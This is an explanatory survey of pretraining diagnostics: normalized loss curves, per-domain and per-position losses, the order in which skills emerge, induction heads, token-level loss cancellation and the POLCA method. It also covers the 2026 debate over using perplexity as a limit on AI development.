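Qiu and colleagues tested this on transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters, which predicted chess moves or image data. With a constant learning rate, the normalized curves of different sizes differed about as much as those of different seeds. When the learning rate decayed to zero, sizes differed by less than the ordinary variation between seeds, for up to the last half of training. This is possible because a run whose loss is high by chance late in training usually also has a high final loss, and dividing by that final loss cancels much of the chance variation. The comparison is also sensitive to a poorly scaled learning rate. When they gave simple feed-forward networks the same learning rate at every width instead of scaling it properly,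 the final losses of the small networks were nearly identical, but their normalized curves separated. *Abra* (2026) reports the same collapse onto one curve in six image-generating models and recommends it as a check during training.

According to Bergsma and colleagues, the training curves of different language models line up only if the models share the same learning-rate schedule, number of training tokens per parameter, and AdamW timescale 1/(γλT), which is the fraction of a T-step run over which the optimizer averages its updates. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in the last two, and their curves don't line up. The curves of the team's own Celerity models, which have 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, mostly line up among models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

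*K2-Horizon* extends the comparison to four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, each trained on 22 trillion tokens. The team divided each loss by its median over the final 1% of steps, which forces the curves to meet at the end, but they also nearly coincide before that. This agreement is weak evidence that the runs were scaled well, because with so much data the curves should be nearly flat anyway. The models don't meet the matching condition, since the 32-billion-parameter model saw about 680 tokens per parameter and the smallest about 5,800. Yet for a constant learning rate, Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives these two models normalized losses of about 1.06 and 1.03 halfway through training, and adding back the irreducible loss brings both closer to 1.

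### What the comparison has caught

The clearest success came from a 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity run whose smoothed training loss showed a visible rise only after 90% of training. Bergsma and colleagues compared the run with a 500-million-parameter reference and found that it had begun to diverge near 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware, so they did not need to search the late training data for a cause. Tests with different batch sizes led them to a numerical error in the program that computed the loss, which occurred only when the hardware processed the batch in pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed the error and restarted from before the divergence, the run followed the reference closely.

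This case shows that the information was available early, but not how often a live monitor would raise false alarms, because someone seems to have used the reference to date the fault after the late rise had been noticed. The run was planned for about 420 billion tokens, so 30% of it was more than 120 billion. The reference also took fairly little compute, since a model with 500 million parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 8% as much.

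The larger Celerity models trained on 234 tokens per parameter fell below the shared curve late in training, but their loss on held-out text still matched the team's projection. They had improved disproportionately on their training text, so the training curve alone would have made them look better than they were. At 20 tokens per parameter, small early deviations from the curve probably came from the warm-up, which took up a different share of training at each model size.

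The comparison would miss some faults. The final loss is unknown during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the divisor that best fits the curve to the reference between 25% and 50% of training. If a fault raised the loss by the same proportion from the first step, as SmolLM3's may roughly have done, that divisor would cancel out the increase. Predicting the final loss from smaller models would avoid this, but the prediction could be poor. The team tested only runs that used AdamW and went through their data once, and a change of data partway through could stop the curve from matching the reference. Restarts, changes of numerical precision and new batch layouts can also move the curve, with or without harming the model, so the team recommends logging them next to the loss.

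## What do separate loss curves for each data domain say about skills?

The comparisons so far treat a run's loss as a single number, but that number is an average over web pages, source code, mathematics and whatever else the mixture contains. If domain d supplies a share w(d) of the tokens and has an average loss L(d), the logged loss is

L = Σ w(d)·L(d)

This sum falls when the model gets better at predicting some kind of text, but it can also fall when only the domains' shares of the tokens change. With a loss of 0.6 on code and 2.2 on web text, raising code from 10% of the tokens to 20% lowers the total from 2.04 to 1.88 without any learning. In *K2-Horizon*, domain curves could have shown how much of the jump from 0.88 to 1.10 between the largest model's two phases came from the change in shares. One could also read a falling loss on code as a sign that the model is learning to program,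 though this is a bolder interpretation.

### Two ways to compute a domain loss

The method that needs less compute uses the losses from the training batch. The data loader keeps a source label with every document, and the job divides the total loss under each label by the number of tokens. Each token needs its own label, because packing can put documents from several sources into one sequence. The forward pass has already computed the losses, so tracking 20 domains adds only 40 numbers to the reduction across GPUs, a loss sum and a token count for each domain. But the curve for a rare domain is noisy, because each batch contains few of its tokens.

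The alternative is to pause training at regular intervals and compute the loss on held-out documents from each domain. The Marin engineers did this for their 8-billion-parameter model with a large part of Paloma, a public collection of test texts grouped by source. The parts they tracked included the C4 web crawl, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Reddit forums, tweets and posts from 4chan. They paid most attention to the English part of C4.

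Training and held-out curves with the same label can disagree. If the mixture repeats a source, the model trains on the same text again, and the training loss falls further than the held-out loss. Leaks of held-out text into the training data have the opposite effect. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, warns that copies of nearly every public benchmark are on GitHub, often with solutions. Adding data meant to improve coding had sometimes also improved the company's results on obscure general knowledge.

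The two texts may also differ in preprocessing. Microsoft AI trains on Wikipedia's raw markup, which is about three times as long as the stripped text. A training loss on Wikipedia would then average over a lot of markup that a plain-text test set doesn't contain.

### Choosing a model by its losses

Microsoft AI uses domain losses to choose between model designs. Its base model has 962 billion parameters, about 35 billion of which are used for each token, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens before a shorter second stage. The company computes losses on nearly 40 held-out sets, including code from private projects, worked solutions it commissioned for advanced mathematics problems, forum discussions, trivia, and conversations between people and AI models. It normalizes each loss against a fixed reference model, averages the results within five categories, and combines the averages into a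 single target. The weights are 50% for coding, 17.5% for mathematics, 17.5% for science and engineering together, 10% for general knowledge, and 5% for multilingual text.

If normalizing means dividing by the reference model's loss, a design that lowers the coding losses by 2% and raises the general-knowledge losses by 5% scores 0.5% better overall. The weights reflect what the company wants from the finished product.

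Losses for separate categories can show trade-offs that are hidden in the total. Microsoft AI converts differences in loss into compute efficiency, much as Reflection did for Beam, with the current design set to 1. That design alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary feed-forward layers. A version with experts in every layer had an efficiency of 0.88 on general knowledge and 0.93 or 0.94 in the other categories. Adding a shared expert, which processes every token, raised efficiency to 0.99 on general knowledge and to between 1.03 and 1.06 in the others. General knowledge had the lowest efficiency both times, but it counts for only a tenth of the target.

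Microsoft AI prefers losses to benchmark accuracy partly because computing a loss takes one pass over existing text, whereas many benchmarks require the model to write long answers and sometimes require a second model to grade them. Benchmark scores also depend on formatting details. One programming benchmark mixes Unix and Windows line endings, and a mathematics benchmark accepts an answer only inside a particular wrapper. During a loss computation, the model always sees the correct preceding text, so an early mistake can't ruin the rest of an answer.

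In older work that supports this approach, Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss score about the same on benchmarks. On the harder benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold. Microsoft AI cites this work when noting that models learn to handle multiple-choice questions only at a surprisingly large scale. A smaller model may therefore know a fact and still score no better than guessing, while its loss on text containing that fact improves.

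A newer test, Ivanov's November 2026 post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compares 19 finished open reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each, Ivanov computed the loss of the base model (the model as it stood after pretraining) on text newer than any of the models' training data. A linear formula using this loss, adjusted for tokenizers, and the model's release date accounted for 90% of the variance in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Part of that fit comes from the release date, since newer models also had more effective training after pretraining.

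It made little difference whether Ivanov used code, web text or a miscellaneous mixture. This supports loss as a measure of general ability, but it gives little support to the idea that each domain's loss tracks a skill of its own. If losses on code and on web text rank models in nearly the same order, a low loss on code may only be a sign of a good model. (The index is too general to reveal whether code loss predicts programming ability better than web loss does.)

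### Better loss, worse answers

Marin's engineers have more direct evidence, because they changed the training data and measured both domain loss and skill. To choose data for the end of their 8-billion-parameter run, they briefly continued training a mostly trained model while lowering the learning rate. In some of these short runs, 30% of the text came from a source reputed to be high quality, such as arXiv or Wikipedia, and the rest came from the usual mixture. A control run used only the usual mixture.

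The loss on held-out text from the favoured sources fell consistently, as expected, but performance on general tasks was worse than in the control run. The engineers' explanation is that papers and encyclopedia articles contain fewer passages that resemble a test, such as multiple-choice questions with answers, than the broader web does.

They then replaced half of the high-quality text with FLAN, a collection of tasks written out as examples. With 70% ordinary text, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text, most runs improved in both loss and task performance. FLAN alone at 30% did worse than the control, so the benefit did not come simply from adding more test-like text. This fits the engineers' explanation but doesn't prove that the models had kept the underlying abilities and lost only the habit of answering questions. An engineer who watched only the losses on papers and Wikipedia would have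 picked the wrong mixture.

### Skills that arrive in a stable order

A model can also learn a skill while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a certain kind of arithmetic, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. The overall loss falls by 2.5/10,000 = 0.00025, far below the step-to-step fluctuation of about 0.012 in the largest K2-Horizon run. On a held-out mathematics set where one token in 100 needs the skill, the loss falls by 0.025, which could be visible if the set stays fixed. Splitting the loss by domain therefore helps when the relevant tokens are concentrated in one domain, and a finer split could help more.

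The form of the test can also make accuracy rise sharply while the loss on the same tokens declines smoothly. If each token of a ten-token answer has a loss of ℓ, the probability of sampling the whole answer is e^(−10ℓ). That probability is 0.7% at a loss of 0.5, 37% at a loss of 0.1 and 61% at a loss of 0.05.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for order in these arrivals. They built 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, giving a country's capital or turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and chained them into 38 composite tasks. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING", which takes both a change of form and a change to capitals. They scored all 91 tasks by exact match at about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models:

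| Family | Models |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion |
| LLM360 | Amber and Crystal, 7 billion each |
| Pythia | 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion |

Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison. They then ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. They report 45 pairs, although nine models make only 36. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, then extracting facts from a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and arithmetic with several steps came near the end. Models usually learned composite tasks after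 their components.

The families used different training data, so the agreement is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on one particular mixture. But it does depend on how learning is defined. When Liu and colleagues instead dated each task by when a model reached a given fraction of its own best accuracy, the consistent order disappeared. The fixed threshold puts every task a model never learned into one group at the end of that model's ranking, which may explain part of the difference. If all nine models fail the same hard tasks, their rankings match on those tasks without providing any information about timing.

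Liu and colleagues also found traces of this order in the models' activations. For each task, they extracted a vector from the activations on prompts that the model answered correctly. Tasks with similar vectors had similar accuracy curves. They reconstructed the curve of a held-out composite task by weighting the other tasks' curves by vector similarity. The reconstructions explained an average of 68% to 84% of the variance, depending on the model. The method needs the other tasks' accuracies at each checkpoint, so it can fill in a missing curve but does not forecast which skill the model will learn next.

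Liu and colleagues draw their contrast with the aggregate loss, not with per-domain losses. The loss curve for mathematical text might well bend when a model learns arithmetic, but they found the order of skills by testing the skills directly.

### Large benchmark drops at a steady loss

Models can also seem to lose skills without a spike in the training loss. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon models went through mid-training, a further stage of next-token prediction on more carefully selected data and longer sequences. At 20,000 steps into this stage, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and by about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training loss showed no spike. By the next checkpoint the team evaluated, both scores had risen above their levels before the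 drop.

The 375-billion-parameter model's scores also dropped sharply but briefly on a reasoning benchmark and a programming benchmark during the last part of mid-training, again without a noticeable change in loss. *K2-Horizon* does not explain the drops. The model is unlikely to have lost knowledge, because its scores recovered quickly. The benchmarks gave the models no worked examples, so a temporary change in how the model formatted its answers could have made a grader reject correct ones, but nobody has confirmed this.

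The scores recovered, so the event fails the persistence test for a structural change, though it would still have mattered to anyone who kept that checkpoint. It is limited evidence about domain loss because the published curve shows the overall training loss, sampled at the same checkpoints as the benchmarks. A loss on held-out questions and answers might have changed.

### How a final space raised the loss on Reddit and Twitter

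Marin's 8-billion-parameter run had the reverse problem. Several domain losses rose after the switch to longer learning-rate decays at step 200,000, although nothing suggested that the model had become worse at reading text from those domains. Losses fell on two versions of C4, Wikipedia, scientific papers and another web crawl, but rose markedly on a sample of 100 Reddit forums, tweets in African American English, 4chan and posts from the "manosphere", a group of online communities for men.

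Loss rose on some Paloma domains during the longer decay because their texts always end in a space, a feature missing from Marin's training text. The longer decay made the model's learned predictions more confident, including the prediction that texts don't end in a space. The model therefore gave the final space a lower probability, which raised the loss on that token. Someone reading these curves as a list of skills could have wrongly concluded that longer decays make the model better at formal writing and worse at slang.

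A rough calculation shows how one token can outweigh all the others. Suppose the probability of the final space in a 20-token tweet drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The loss on that token rises from 6.9 to 11.5, which adds 0.23 to the tweet's average. If the loss on each of the other 19 tokens falls by 0.03, the average still rises by 0.20. In a 1,000-token article with the same changes, the final space adds less than 0.005, and the average falls by about 0.025. The effect is therefore largest in short texts, which would fit the rise in loss on tweets and forum posts.

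Most of the affected losses began to decline again after the initial jump. Stripping the space from the test texts or leaving the last token out of the average would have avoided the confusion. This case qualifies Microsoft AI's argument that losses are less sensitive to format than benchmarks. A formatting mismatch doesn't ruin the predictions for the rest of the text, but it still adds to the average loss, and the added loss can be arbitrarily large if the model gives a token a very low probability.

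A second rise in loss during the same run is still unexplained. At about 3.8 trillion tokens, the engineers began their first long cooldown, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its value over the next trillion tokens. They also replaced their main web collection, DCLM Baseline, with a more heavily filtered version and filled about 30% of the mixture with papers, mathematics, encyclopedia text and similar sources. The loss on English C4, which they had been watching most closely, rose substantially. Yet the resulting model scored 65.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, compared with 63.9% for the similarly sized OLMo 2.

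The engineers suspect that the filtered collection differs more from C4 in formatting than the original did, but they have not investigated. Consistent with this, the C4 loss settled considerably lower than it had with DCLM after they switched to a different web collection, Nemotron-CC, and raised the learning rate again. The second cooldown, which used mostly Nemotron-CC, also produced no such rise. But that cooldown went to a lower learning rate, used larger batches and added a penalty on the output logits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the web data. The engineers caution that the lower C4 loss may mean only that C4 and Nemotron-CC had similar preprocessing.

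### OpenAI and Anthropic on loss as a yardstick

In late 2026, discussion of how loss relates to ability moved from single runs to whole generations of models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for OpenAI's view that the many techniques for building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress (or equivalently to predict) a very large body of text. On this view, perplexity should serve as a common measure of progress across companies.

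OpenAI has published loss figures for one domain, its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures cover 13 base models, measured on a fixed set of held-out text from that code. The average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

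Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not predict which ones. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

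Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) questions the measurements because OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting for it, and because the held-out set is small. Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, which would inflate their results on a code test. Ivanov found similar results for code and web text, which makes this less worrying, at least for open models.

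Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

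Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful behaviour. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on how low loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

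Ivanov's data indicate the rough size of this gap. Among the open models, scores at a fixed base-model loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. This is compatible with the findings of Du and colleagues, who compared models before any such later training, and it matters little to an engineer comparing checkpoints within one pretraining run. Pachocki also doesn't propose relying on perplexity alone.

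Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes the remaining objection, that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable. Marin's model accidentally did something similar, on a much smaller scale, when it learned to expect no space at the end of a tweet.

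## What appears when loss is split by token type, position or example?

A domain loss still averages over very different tokens, as the final space in Marin's test texts showed. Engineers can also group tokens by their position in the text or by how common they are, or track each token's loss separately.

### How a sudden drop disappears

Suppose the loss on 99% of tokens falls by 0.05 every 500 steps. The other 1% require a skill that the model acquires between steps 10,500 and 11,000, and their loss drops from 5 to 3.

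| Step | Common tokens (99%) | Rare tokens (1%) | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.0200 |
| 10,500 | 2.95 | 5.00 | 2.9705 |
| 11,000 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 2.9010 |
| 11,500 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 2.8515 |

The average loss falls by 0.0495, then 0.0695, then 0.0495 again. The new skill adds only 0.02 to the second fall, which is less than twice the step-to-step fluctuation in the largest K2-Horizon run. Averaging over a few hundred steps would make the extra fall detectable, but could not distinguish it from the effect of a slightly easier stretch of text. If loss on the common tokens had risen by 0.02 in that interval instead of falling, the average would not have changed.

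### Loss by position in the text

Later tokens are usually easier to predict, because the model has more text to draw on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this with an in-context learning score:

score = L(500) − L(50)

where L(i) is the average loss on the i-th token of a sequence. A score of −0.4 means that the model predicts the 500th token 0.4 nats better than the 50th.

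"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and compared their loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of the context. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. The overall loss curve has a small bump in the same window, and the split by position shows that the models were getting better at using earlier context to predict later tokens.

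The final gap was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. Large models predict better at every position but gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The score therefore helps detect this one event but is nearly useless for tracking progress afterwards. It can even get worse when a model improves. If L(50) falls by 0.1 and L(500) stays the same, the gap shrinks by 0.1.

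A running job can log the score with almost no extra compute. With 4,096 sequences per batch, as in the largest K2-Horizon run, and the standard deviation of 2.5 nats assumed earlier, the average loss at one position has a standard error of 0.04 nats. The difference between two positions has a standard error of about 0.055, so a jump of 0.25 would be visible within a few steps. But the job should count positions from the start of each document. In a packed sequence, the 500th token may be the tenth token of a new document, so a change in document lengths could change the score even if the model stayed the same.

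### What induction heads do

In the same window, Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. They define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice in a row. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of that token. The usual measure of the first property is the prefix-matching score. For a sequence of n tokens followed by its repeat, it is

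(1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. A head that always looks at exactly the right token scores 1.

The mechanism normally takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head can then attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. A one-layer transformer can't do this, and the one-layer models never developed the large gap.

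Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Each head could blend a position's key with the key before it:

k′(j) = s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j − 1)

where the head learns s, a number between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change did develop the gap, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This also helps rule out the learning-rate schedule as the cause. In the ordinary small models, the jump came at 1 to 3 billion tokens and the warm-up ended at 1.5 billion, so the two overlapped. The altered models had the same warm-up, but the jump moved.

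### What happens when the heads are removed

The most direct evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the gap in small attention-only models. They call the evidence suggestive for small models that also had feed-forward layers, and they did no ablations in their full-scale models. The largest models also had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each, so a match in timing between the heads and the score is weaker evidence there.

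In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) extended the ablations to 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss gap between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference between the two effects shrank as model size increased. Below 160 million parameters, neither removal reduced the gap noticeably more than removing random heads did, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results in small models.

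Few-shot accuracy, here the share of correct answers after ten worked examples, depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. A jump in the score is therefore poor evidence that induction heads have enabled the model to learn a task from examples. They may still contribute to this ability, since many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

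Even simple copying doesn't always depend on a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models, which eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement on a repeated random block. The effect was smallest in GPT-2-large, which has 720 heads. Other heads evidently compensate. The appearance of induction heads counts as a structural change because the new behaviour lasts, recurs across models and responds to interventions. However, a fall in one head's prefix-matching score may make little difference to the model.

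### Predicting when the jump comes

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with many combinations of batch size and sequence length. They dated the start of the rise in the prefix-matching score and fitted the formula

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates, B the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference, in a comparison that used existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. For 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. A later jump in one of two runs may therefore reflect only its smaller batches.

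The formula does not fit every training recipe well. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on sequences of 8,192 tokens, with about a million tokens per step. For these models, the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed 1 to 3 billion. The models' long warm-up might explain some of the delay.

Saved checkpoints often come too late to capture the jump. OLMo's first checkpoint after the start of training is at step 1,000, after 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues think the jump has probably happened by then. Logging loss by position during training would record it.

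### Loss by word frequency and word sequence

Tokens also differ in how well simple counts can predict them. A word's unigram probability is its overall frequency, and its 5-gram probability is its frequency after the four words before it. Chang and colleagues (2024) saw predictions shift from single-word frequencies to longer sequences in five 117-million-parameter GPT-2 models. Michaelov and colleagues saw the same shift in transformers with up to 12 billion parameters and in other models with fewer than 170 million. They also measured how well such counts explain the predictions.

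They took about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences that were absent from the training data, and fitted at each checkpoint

log p = a + b₁·log p₁ + b₅·log p₅ + c·s

Here p is the model's probability for the word, p₁ and p₅ are the word's unigram and 5-gram probabilities, and s measures how similar the word's meaning is to that of the preceding words. The weight b₁ rises sharply at first, then falls while b₅ rises, and eventually both level off. When b₁ peaks, the formula explains between 86% and 98% of the variance in the model's log-probabilities. The fit then worsens, most in the largest models, but the formula never explains less than 50% of the variance.

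This analysis describes the model's predictions instead of splitting its loss, but a training job could run it whenever it pauses for validation. It needs only a fixed list of words and a table of counts, and counts from a different corpus gave nearly the same results. Sorting the vocabulary into ten frequency bands and logging the loss for each band at every step, as is done for domains, would take less compute.

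Overlapping categories can make training appear to have a stage that it doesn't have. Similarity of meaning computed from one set of word vectors was strongly correlated with word frequency, at 0.67 to 0.69. Its correlation with the model's log-probabilities peaked at about the same time as frequency's did, which made it look as if models learned meaning and frequency together. Similarity computed from another set of vectors had a correlation of only about 0.35 with frequency, and its correlation with the log-probabilities peaked later. Most of the difference between the two sets disappeared once the regression accounted for frequency and word sequences.

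Categories are more reliable when an engineer knows what each token requires. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of made-up multiplication facts, in which the symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next. With 200 facts in a sequence, the model could answer about 90% of the questions by copying an earlier fact, so overall accuracy would have mostly reflected copying. With 50 facts, it could answer only 45% that way, so lengthening the sequences would raise the average accuracy even of a model that could only copy. On a separate test set where copying was impossible, accuracy stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly.

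### Gains on some tokens and losses on others

Learning to copy also makes some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. During the jump, the loss fell for the ending of "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. It rose for "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Xia and colleagues (2023) also found individual examples whose losses rose while the average fell.

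Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much such changes cancel. If Δℓ is the change in one token's loss between two checkpoints and there are n tokens, they define

M = Σ|Δℓ| / n and D = 1 − |ΣΔℓ| / Σ|Δℓ|

so that the average loss changes by M(1 − D) in absolute value. If one token improves by 1.0 and another gets worse by 0.9, M is 0.95, D is about 0.95, and the average falls by only 0.05.

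For models with 14 to 472 million parameters, plotting loss against training steps on logarithmic scales gives two nearly straight lines that meet at around 5,000 steps. After that bend, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest. OLMo 7B's curve has the same kind of bend, after which each doubling lowered the loss by 3.6%. During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. Smaller individual changes (lower M) reduced progress 1.5-fold, and more cancellation (higher D) reduced it tenfold.

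A high D does not prove that learning one skill makes the model worse at another. Random changes in each token's loss, with a standard deviation of 0.63 nats around an average improvement of 0.025 nats, would also give an M of 0.5 and a D of 0.95. Mircea and colleagues reduced the effect of short-lived fluctuations by comparing step t with step 2t, and found that the gradients of different tokens increasingly opposed one another. But some opposition is unavoidable as training slows, because the gradients must sum to zero at a minimum of the average loss. More evidence is therefore needed to show that recognizable skills compete, although the cancellation itself is well supported.

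A job can log M and D if it computes the loss on the same held-out tokens at each validation pause and keeps every token's loss. For 10 million tokens, that takes 40 megabytes per checkpoint. The interval between checkpoints must stay fixed because D shrinks as they move further apart, so a change in the validation schedule could look like a change in learning.

### Splitting one token's loss along many directions

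Predicting a single token may depend on several skills, so a sudden change may not be visible even in that token's own loss curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore split each token's loss further by the direction in which the parameters moved. They call the method projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA).

If the parameters move by a small amount Δθ between two checkpoints, the loss on token x changes by approximately g(x)·Δθ, where g(x) is the gradient of that token's loss. Both are vectors with one entry per parameter. Given a set of unit vectors b at right angles to one another that together cover every direction, the product splits into separate parts:

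g(x)·Δθ = Σ (b·g(x))(b·Δθ)

Suppose training moves the model's parameters by 0.1 along one direction, where the gradient of the token's loss is −3, and by 0.2 along another, where the gradient is 1. The loss falls by only 0.1, but POLCA reports the two contributions, −0.3 and 0.2, separately.

The gradient itself changes along the way, so POLCA adds a curvature term, ½λ(x,b)(b·Δθ)². With a curvature λ of 4, the first contribution becomes −0.3 + 0.02 = −0.28. Computing λ for every token would cost too much. But the change in a gradient along b is roughly the curvature times the distance moved, and the distance is the same for every token. Dividing one token's change by the whole dataset's change cancels the distance and leaves

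λ(x,b) ≈ λ(X,b) · (b·Δg(x)) / (b·Δg(X))

where X is the dataset and Δg the change in the gradient between the checkpoints. In practice the curvature term made little difference to the results.

Covering every direction would take as many vectors as there are parameters. Kangaslahti and colleagues used 50 in their first experiment, so the contributions from these directions may not add up to the full change in loss. At regular checkpoints, they added the direction in which the loss curved most strongly, after removing the directions they already had. For each token, they then kept a running total of the contributions from each direction, which gave one curve per direction, and used a clustering algorithm to group tokens with similar curves.

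### What POLCA found in arithmetic and English

The first test used a 9-million-parameter transformer that added pairs of three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer by position but did not isolate the tokens that require carrying a 1. In the best cluster, 51% of tokens involved a carry, which is close to chance, since two random digits sum to 10 or more 45% of the time. In the best POLCA cluster, 97% of tokens did. That cluster contained 74% of the carry tokens, not counting those the algorithm set aside as outliers.

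These labels come from the sums themselves, so they are a real check on the clusters. The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because its result is the best from up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss gives only one set of curves. Random directions also did well, with a best cluster that was 90% carries. Much of the success in finding carries therefore seems to come from splitting the loss at all, and less from choosing the directions carefully.

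The choice mattered more for the timing of the changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated each curve's breakthrough as the time t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the loss along one direction and Δ is 100 steps. (On a falling curve, this picks out the point where a steep drop levels off.) They called a cluster's breakthrough hidden if its average date came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened. This was true of 35.5% of POLCA clusters, 3.1% of clusters from random directions and none from the ordinary loss. But the formula returns a date for every curve, including one that only wanders, so a late date doesn't establish that anything sudden happened.

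The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the curves for noun phrases that rename a preceding noun mirrored those for similar phrases in lists. The labels were based on parts of speech and a reading of the ten examples nearest the middle of each cluster. These results are suggestive at best, because there were no known skills to compare them with.

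### How selection can create a drop

Before clustering, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded every token whose loss rose along the direction being analyzed. This removed an average of 47% of the tokens per direction in arithmetic and 53% in English. Selecting tokens by how their loss changed can make noise look like a breakthrough. Suppose 10,000 loss curves change randomly, with each change between checkpoints having mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The average of all the curves is flat, but the average of the half that fell between the ninth and tenth checkpoints drops by 0.4 in that interval and stays down afterwards.

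Clustering by shape can produce a milder version of this effect. One test is to select the tokens in one run and check whether the drop also appears in a second run with a different seed. Groups fixed in advance, such as frequency bands, avoid the problem.

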